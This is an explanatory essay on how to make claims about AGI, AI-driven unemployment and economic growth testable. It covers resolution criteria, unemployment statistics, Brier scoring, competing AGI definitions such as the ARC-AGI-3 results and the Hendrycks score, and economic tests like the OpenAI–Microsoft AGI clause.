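# Making Claims about AGI, Technological Unemployment and AI-Driven Growth Testable

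## What makes a claim about AI testable

Three claims about advanced AI are common in public debate: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, that it is likely to cause technological unemployment, and that it will push economic growth above historical norms. AGI loosely means AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being, though researchers dispute the exact meaning. Technological unemployment occurs when labour-saving technology eliminates work faster than new work is created. To settle disputes about such claims, forecasters use operationalisation, which means restating a claim in terms of something observable so that people who disagree would accept the same test.

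### The claims in their usual form

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes several business leaders on jobs. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that AI "will eliminate jobs". Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Dimon's statement would be true even if AI eliminated only one job. Altman's has no date and leaves open how large a class is. Amodei's is much more testable because it has a number and a deadline, but it says only that AI "could" have this effect. If unemployment is 5% in 2030, Amodei can still maintain that 15% had been possible.

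The same word makes disagreements look sharper than they are. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) set Amodei's warning against the view of Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. But the lack of a significant effect by mid-2026 is weak evidence about what could happen by 2030. In November the warning was back in the news in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), this time about some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Five years from that article is 2031, and the variable has changed from the unemployment rate to a kind of job.

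One working system would prove the claim "AGI is possible", but no failure to build one could refute it, because the claim sets no deadline. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, also gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

A claim that AI will raise economic growth is hard to test unless it says by how much. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that the US economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so on one reading growth of 2.5% would be enough. Other writers mean "explosive growth", which is usually 30% a year or more for the whole world. Two people can therefore agree with the claim while expecting growth rates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

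### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim about AI needs a variable, a threshold, a date, a source that decides the outcome, and a probability. The first four make up the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecasting question. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives the example of asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026, preferably with the source of the rating named, instead of asking "Will Congress do a good job?"

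The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends the Clairvoyance Test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and credits it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future could tell you definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask what you meant. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

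Amodei's claim might come out like this:

> There is a 20% probability that the US unemployment rate published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics will be 10% or higher in at least one month before the end of 2030.

The 20% is only an illustration, but every other part required a decision that the original wording left open. One month at 10% is a much weaker event than a whole year at 10%. The date also matters. Korinek and colleagues model three paths for the US economy up to 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. Nearly all the divergence between them comes after 2027, so a test that closes in 2027 could hardly distinguish them.

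A threshold also has to be larger than the noise in the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the unemployment rate from a monthly household survey, and in September 2025 a monthly change had to be at least 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant at 90% confidence. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points by 2030, which is too small to detect in a monthly change.

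Even an excellent source can fail to publish the figure a question depends on. BLS collected no household data for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down, and it did not collect them later, so there is no US unemployment rate for that month (BLS, *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*). The series resumed at 4.6% for November (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, 2025). A question about October's rate would have had no answer unless it included a fall-back rule, which Metaculus advises. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions.

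A claim that includes numbers and dates can still be hard to test if its other terms are vague. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that they needed an arbiter because they had not agreed on what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly.

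### The economic measures

Five official or semi-official statistics do most of the work as variables.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services produced within a country (US Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary, *Gross domestic product (GDP)*). Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left over after accounting for increases in labour and capital. If output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 2%, and labour earns 60% of income and capital 40%, then TFP growth is 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = 1.6%.

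The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that unemployed people must have actively looked for work in the past four weeks and be available to start, though people waiting to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that either has a job or is looking for one. OpenStax's *How Economists Define and Compute Unemployment Rate* uses figures from November 2021, when the US had 262.0 million adults, of whom 155.2 million were employed and 6.9 million were unemployed. That gives a participation rate of 61.8% and an unemployment rate of 4.2%. If two million of the unemployed had given up looking, the unemployment rate would have dropped to about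 3% without anyone finding a job, and only the participation rate would have shown that they had left the labour force.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Korinek and colleagues, puts it at about 60%. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. These figures cannot both describe the same measure of the same economy. Someone who bet that the labour share would fall below 55% would already have won by the Axios figure, but would still be about five points away by Anthropic's.

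### What would have happened without AI

If unemployment reaches 10% in 2029, that will settle the forecast above, but it won't show that AI was responsible. The US rate went well past 10% in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says a headline should claim neither more nor less than its resolution criteria, so a headline like "AI causes mass unemployment" would break that rule here.

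Testing a causal claim about AI requires a comparison with the same economy without AI. Nobody can observe that economy, but researchers can model it. Korinek and colleagues express their results as gaps from a no-AI path. In their extreme scenario, wages in office, sales, professional and management work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. No statistical agency will publish that figure, so testing it depends on both sides accepting the same baseline.

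The other way is to compare groups that AI affects to different degrees. Karger and colleagues describe a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, where one would expect a larger fall if AI were the cause. AI could still be a cause, since firms may hire less in anticipation of it, but the Danish result makes other explanations, such as a general drop in demand for those occupations, harder to dismiss. A test should therefore state in advance which groups of workers will be compared, and at which firms.

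### From capability to adoption to outcome

Several steps separate an AI system from an unemployment figure. Capability is what AI systems can do, adoption is how widely people and firms use them, and the outcome is what then happens to jobs and output. Anton Korinek remarked in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", there will be no economic impact.

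Korinek and colleagues combine the first two steps by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of individual performances of those tasks in which people use it. (One contract review is one performance of the task of reviewing contracts.) For mid-2026 they estimate 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4% of the economy's work. Their assumptions for 2030 are as follows.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
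|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (capability) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI within those tasks (adoption) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI (outcome) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment rate (outcome) | about 3.9% | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The last two rows depend on further assumptions about how much AI raises productivity in each task, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how easily displaced workers change occupation. Very different situations can also produce the 12% in the third row. For example, 20% capability and 60% adoption would give the same figure with much weaker AI in much wider use.

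Adoption is also hard to measure. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, according to the US Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use. Both figures are higher than the share of work that involves AI, because firms that have adopted it use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

Karger and colleagues call economic predictions about AI "joint forecasts" because they combine predictions about capability and diffusion. They also depend on a third belief, about what follows for jobs or growth. Suppose two forecasters both give an 18% chance to some large economic effect. One thinks the capability is 90% likely, wide adoption 40% likely if the capability arrives, and the effect 50% likely after that. The other's probabilities for the same steps are 25%, 90% and 80%. Leaving aside other routes to the effect, both sets multiply to 18%,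 although the forecasters disagree about every step. If the effect doesn't appear, separate questions about each step show which one went wrong, while the total alone does not. In a survey run with a Chicago Fed economist, Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and not adoption.

### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A scenario describes one possible future. A forecast gives the probability of a future, or a best guess with a range. A model derives results from assumptions. People often confuse the three, partly because they all produce dated numbers.

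The table above is an example. Korinek and colleagues write of their scenarios that "we attach no probabilities to them", but the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) reads like a prediction from the company. The 15% growth comes from the extreme scenario, which some of the economists who reviewed the work thought was better read as a thought experiment. Anthropic also surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found that around 10% held views in line with the extreme scenario, but that figure doesn't measure how likely the scenario is.

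Evidence tests a scenario, a forecast and a model in different ways. If US growth in 2030 is 2%, that doesn't make the extreme scenario wrong, because nobody claimed it would happen. The same result would count against a forecaster who gave 15% growth a probability of 90%. It would count against the model only if capability, adoption and the other inputs had been near their values in the extreme scenario. Even then, its builders would have to check whether growth was held down by something the model leaves out, such as robotics, recessions or financial turmoil.

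A conditional forecast combines a forecast with a scenario by giving the probability of an outcome if the stated scenario comes true. For example, if AI can do half of all office work by 2030, there is a 40% probability that unemployment will exceed 8%. Such a forecast can be scored only if the condition is met.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe rather than exaggerating it.

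Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast about 1,500 real questions that resolved in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If the event happens, the better forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.09 to 0.16. But three times in ten it does not happen, and the worse forecaster has the lower error, 0.36 to 0.49. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about nine times as large. It would take over 300 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to be two standard errors from zero.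 In the simulations in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a fairly large difference in skill was likewise statistically significant less than half the time with 100 questions.

Big claims about AI yield far fewer than 300 independent questions. Unemployment, participation and the labour share would probably move together if AI displaced many workers, so ten questions about them might provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. Forecasters can build a track record faster on questions that resolve soon, such as those about next year's adoption figures, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasts for 2050.

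## Defining AGI by what a system can do

Testing the claim that AGI is possible requires a rule for recognising AGI. Many proposed rules depend only on what a system can do, not on how widely people use it or what happens to the economy. They differ in which abilities to test, which humans to compare the system with, and what score is high enough.

### Origins of the term

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 and suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book described AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, and as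 able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Neither definition included a test for whether a system qualifies as AGI.

The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world's best chess player but could do little else. Early ideas of a general machine often included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car, and a later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that robots continued to have trouble handling objects, and that common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person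 can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023 Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled human, "Expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. *Levels of AGI* placed ChatGPT and Gemini at the Emerging level. Most earlier writers used "AGI" to mean something closer to the Competent level.

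The percentiles are more precise than the rest of the scheme. According to Scientific American, the 2023 paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Two people could therefore agree on what ChatGPT can do and still assign it different levels.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to fill this gap in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system would then get a percentile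 for each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Most adults would not beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. The real share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others.

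Burnell and colleagues do not specify which profile would count as AGI. They illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems, because several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition, still lack good tests.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do set a threshold in *A Definition of AGI*. A system is AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and adapt the kinds of tests used on people. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

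| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what another person knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
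| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a sound or image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. With such an uneven profile, which researchers call "jagged", the total depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50% if the three memory domains did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They write that a system with 90% overall but zero for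 memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is a higher standard than a college degree. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore also doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability.

The definition consists of task descriptions and examples, and people grade systems by hand using the best tests available. A company therefore can't reach 100% just by training on a fixed set of questions. But two graders may give the same system different scores, so a forecasting question based on this definition should name the grader.

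### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a system can perform well just by practising a lot. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard the new tasks were. By this standard, someone who becomes good at a game after 100 rounds is more intelligent than a program that needs a million, other things being equal.

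ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, turns this into a definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where an AGI is a system that could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to infer the rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, and must discover the rules and the goal.

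The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed the level as the baseline. Excluding people who failed makes this baseline tougher than the median of everyone who tried. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

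The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, where entries must run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

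The top ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes a model its observations and manages its memory. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At low reasoning effort the gap was much wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

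Other teams also found that the harness affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of those two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% with a compressed open-source model on a single graphics card, and credits many design and training choices rather than any single component. These scores therefore measure a model together with its harness. ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard one.

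Whether GPT-6 Astra learns "as efficiently" as a human depends on what one counts. With the more generous harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts. The action count also excludes what the model learned in training, although prior experience is part of Chollet's definition.

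### One system under five definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because ARC Prize has examined it in detail. The first row of the table is a loose definition often used in public debate.

| Definition | What would count as AGI | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Beats educated adults at many cognitive tasks | Success on whichever tasks the claimant selects | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Median skilled human on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Cannot decide |
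| Burnell and colleagues | No fixed threshold; a weak faculty rules it out | Cannot decide |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten domains | Probably not |
| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not established |

Someone who wants to answer yes can easily find support in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and in mathematics and writing, where even GPT-5 got full marks.

*Levels of AGI* doesn't settle whether a model is Competent, because nobody has fixed the set of tasks to test it on. In early 2026, Todd judged that the models of the time were Emerging but not Competent. He argued that they were worse than almost all humans at managing projects lasting more than a couple of days, at learning from long experience and at knowing how confident to be. He also wrote that leading models could not finish Pokémon games that children can beat, but by July OpenAI had reported that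 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Overcoming every weakness on such a list would show that a system is Competent only if the list was complete.

We could use the framework of Burnell and colleagues to determine whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, but someone would first have to run the tests to find its percentile for each of the ten faculties.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the fourth answer is an inference. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would put GPT-6 Astra only three points above GPT-5's 57%. It would also need full marks for storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. The harness that took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9% helps it keep track of earlier work. Burnell and colleagues would count that, since they ask how well a system retains information, not how it does so. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts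 as a workaround that hides the lack of real long-term memory.

ARC Prize itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Although a very low score could have been good evidence that a system was not AGI, ARC-AGI-3 is a poor way to resolve a question about whether AGI exists. It works well for a question about whether AI can learn unfamiliar games.

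Aguilera Briones (2026) made a similar comparison in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on performance at selected tasks. *Levels of AGI*, the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's approach did not support it, and the claim could not be decided under a definition based on economic substitution without evidence about labour. Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "well-educated adult", because beating such a person at many tasks is far easier than matching them in every domain.

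Aguilera Briones also rated each definition on five criteria, including whether it can be turned into a test and whether it specifies a standard of comparison. The performance definition rated low on four of the five, and no definition rated high on all five. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that independent raters therefore need to check the ratings. Some of the evidence is also out of date, because the case that AGI has not been reached under Chollet's approach rested on the 24% score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, and the 2026 winner scored 91%. Anyone who still holds that position under his approach now has to argue that the puzzles cover too little.

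### Which humans, which tasks

The definitions above use at least four human standards: an unskilled person, a median skilled person, a well-educated adult with no weak domains, and an ordinary member of the public who finished a game. A system can meet one standard and fail another even when everyone agrees on what it can do. Human performance also depends on tools, since people do much better at mathematics with a computer than with a pencil. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools as the AI.

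Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, expresses the dependence on tasks mathematically. A claim about a system A has to specify a set of tasks τ, a distribution μ that gives the probability of drawing each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget B for things like computing power and time. The system's general performance is then its average score over tasks drawn from that distribution:

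> G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Suppose a system scores 0.95 on 90% of tasks and 0.2 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.875. If the hard tasks made up 30% of the total, the same system would average 0.725. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. With the original mix, this is 0.95 if the share is 90%, but only 0.2 if it is 95%. A system can therefore have a fairly high average and still fail a requirement to be reliable at nearly all tasks.

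Majumdar concludes that a claim to AGI without these details is undefined rather than false. He also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This matters less in practice because testers can still estimate how one system performs by sampling tasks and reporting a margin of error.

High scores may also fail to carry over to everyday use. In Scientific American, Mitchell points out that a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many related things, but a machine with the same score may not. It may have seen similar questions in training, and it may give a different answer when asked again. Keeping the questions private and repeating the test help with these problems, but they don't show whether a system can handle a real job over several weeks. Burnell and colleagues say cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work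 it will do.

### Moving thresholds and interested parties

Critics often complain that people raise the standard for AGI whenever a system meets it. ARC Prize has produced three generations of its benchmark and is looking for ideas for the next. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its researchers expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI, but GPT-6 Astra crossed that line within six months.

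There are good reasons to replace a test that no longer distinguishes between systems, and ARC Prize had not promised to call a high scorer AGI. Aguilera Briones suggests checking whether a revision applies only to future results, and whether people can still interpret the old ones. ARC-AGI's revisions were public and numbered, but scores on different versions can't be compared directly. The simplest way to protect a bet from revisions is to name the version in advance.

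Some of the people who define AGI also stand to gain if a system is judged to have reached it. Google DeepMind wrote two of the frameworks above and builds Gemini. OpenAI had an interest in showing that a harness was holding back its scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra found a similar gap, which is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. An interest doesn't make a definition wrong, but Aguilera Briones argues that readers should know who wrote it, who profits, who decides whether a system has passed and who can change the rules.

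### Whether to keep the term

Some researchers would rather stop talking about AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines, because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn flexibly but plan badly.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make a related argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say humans seem general only because we judge ourselves by tasks humans are good at. For example, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak compared with a chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.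 Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

One proposal is to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measured by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and could also do tasks we can't. This avoids the word "general", but someone still has to decide which tasks are important and how fast is fast enough. Todd prefers to name specific abilities, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work. These are easier to test and may matter more than whether a system qualifies for a particular label.

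The case for keeping the term is that a definition can be useful without capturing what intelligence really is. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Two people who disagree about whether humans are truly general can still settle a bet about AGI if they agree to use the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, a named grader and a score of 100%. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that semantics matter when a field takes AGI as its goal, since a bad definition could lead researchers to imitate humans unnecessarily. That is a reason to choose research goals carefully, but people can still use an agreed definition to test a claim.

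A stipulated definition limits what the winner can conclude. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. A system could score 100% and still be too expensive to replace many workers, while a system with no long-term memory could replace a great many despite scoring below 100%.

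## Defining AGI by the work it replaces or the growth it causes

Because a cognitive score doesn't predict economic effects, some people define AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

An economist would need a more precise definition than this to check whether AGI had arrived. "Most" could mean more than half of all tasks, jobs or pay, and "outperform" may or may not include being cheaper. If physical work counts, AGI needs capable robots as well as clever software. Todd takes the charter to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. That standard is much harder to meet than outperforming people at 51% of tasks, and it includes price, since employers care what they pay.

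The mix of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. In 1800 most American workers were in farming. Machines now do most of that work, but this doesn't count as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now a small part of the economy. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping's share of the economy would shrink in the same way. AI could keep taking over work for decades without ever doing "most" of the valuable work, unless the definition refers to the jobs and wages of a particular year.

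Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that deals with some of these problems. As *Economic Turing Test* describes it, an employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a job. If the agent does the job well enough and then turns out to be a machine, AI has passed for that job. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Testers could use a fixed basket of jobs, as economists use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries.

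Weighting by pay makes a big difference. Suppose an economy has two workers who earn $200,000 each and eight who earn $40,000 each. An AI that can do only the two well-paid jobs covers 20% of the workers but 56% of the pay, so it passes the 50% threshold. Critics object that the weighting favours white-collar work, where AI has advanced fastest, and that the threshold is arbitrary. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is transforming the economy. That's reasonable in conversation, but people betting on the test need to agree on a number.

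### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also had legal consequences. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Simon Willison, 2026) traces the wording. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

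Profit is a poor guide to what a system can do. Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit a year, mainly by selling phones. Conversely, if several companies had equally good AGIs, competition could leave them all with little profit. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so someone might have had to decide whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion before they had earned it.

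In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged.

The companies announced new terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The new terms depend on dates, which are much harder to dispute than whether a system is AGI.

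### Ability, replacement and output

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, prefers a test based on growth. *AGI*, a survey of definitions by the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarises it as world GDP growth of 10% a year, compared with about 3% now. Statistical agencies already publish the data, so this is one of the easiest definitions to check, but someone would still have to specify how many years that growth must last and whether AI must be the cause.

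"Transformative AI" is a broader idea. Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found that people used the term for AI with effects ranging from those of electricity to those of the Industrial Revolution, and suggested calling the larger kind "radically transformative AI". In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI numerically, as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere that was profitable. Under this definition, such a system could exist before growth had changed at all, because people might not yet be using it widely.

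All these definitions mention the economy, but they measure different things:

| Definition | What would count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms people at most valuable work | Ability |
| Economic Turing test | AI could do jobs that account for half of all pay | Ability |
| Reported Microsoft agreement | Systems able to earn about $100 billion | Ability to make a profit |
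| Economic substitution | AI does most of the work that people used to be paid for | Work replaced |
| Nadella's test | World growth of 10% a year | Output |
| Cotra's transformative AI | Growth of 20–30% if use were as wide as is profitable | Potential output |

METR uses AGI to mean a system that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, even on projects that take months. "Automates" could mean either that AI can do the work or that it already does.

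These definitions can give very different verdicts on the same system. Suppose that in January 2028 a company releases a system that can do any job done entirely at a computer as well as a skilled person, and that these jobs make up 55% of all pay. The system would pass the economic Turing test immediately. It would also meet OpenAI's definition, if "most" means more than half of pay and the system's price doesn't matter.

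Now suppose the system costs $200 for each hour of human work it replaces, while the people who do that work cost $50. If its price halves every year, it will cost the same as they do in 2030 and $25 in 2031. Firms then have to rewrite contracts, check the results and decide who is liable for mistakes, so by the end of 2031 they use it for only a tenth of the work it can do, or 5.5% of all work by pay. It therefore fails the substitution test by a wide margin.

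It also fails Nadella's test. Doing 5.5% of the work at half the price saves 2.75% of the wage bill. If wages are 60% of national income, that comes to about 1.65% of GDP. Even if the whole gain arrived in one year, it would raise growth from 3% to less than 5%. So after four years the system would be AGI by ability, but not by the amount of work replaced or by growth.

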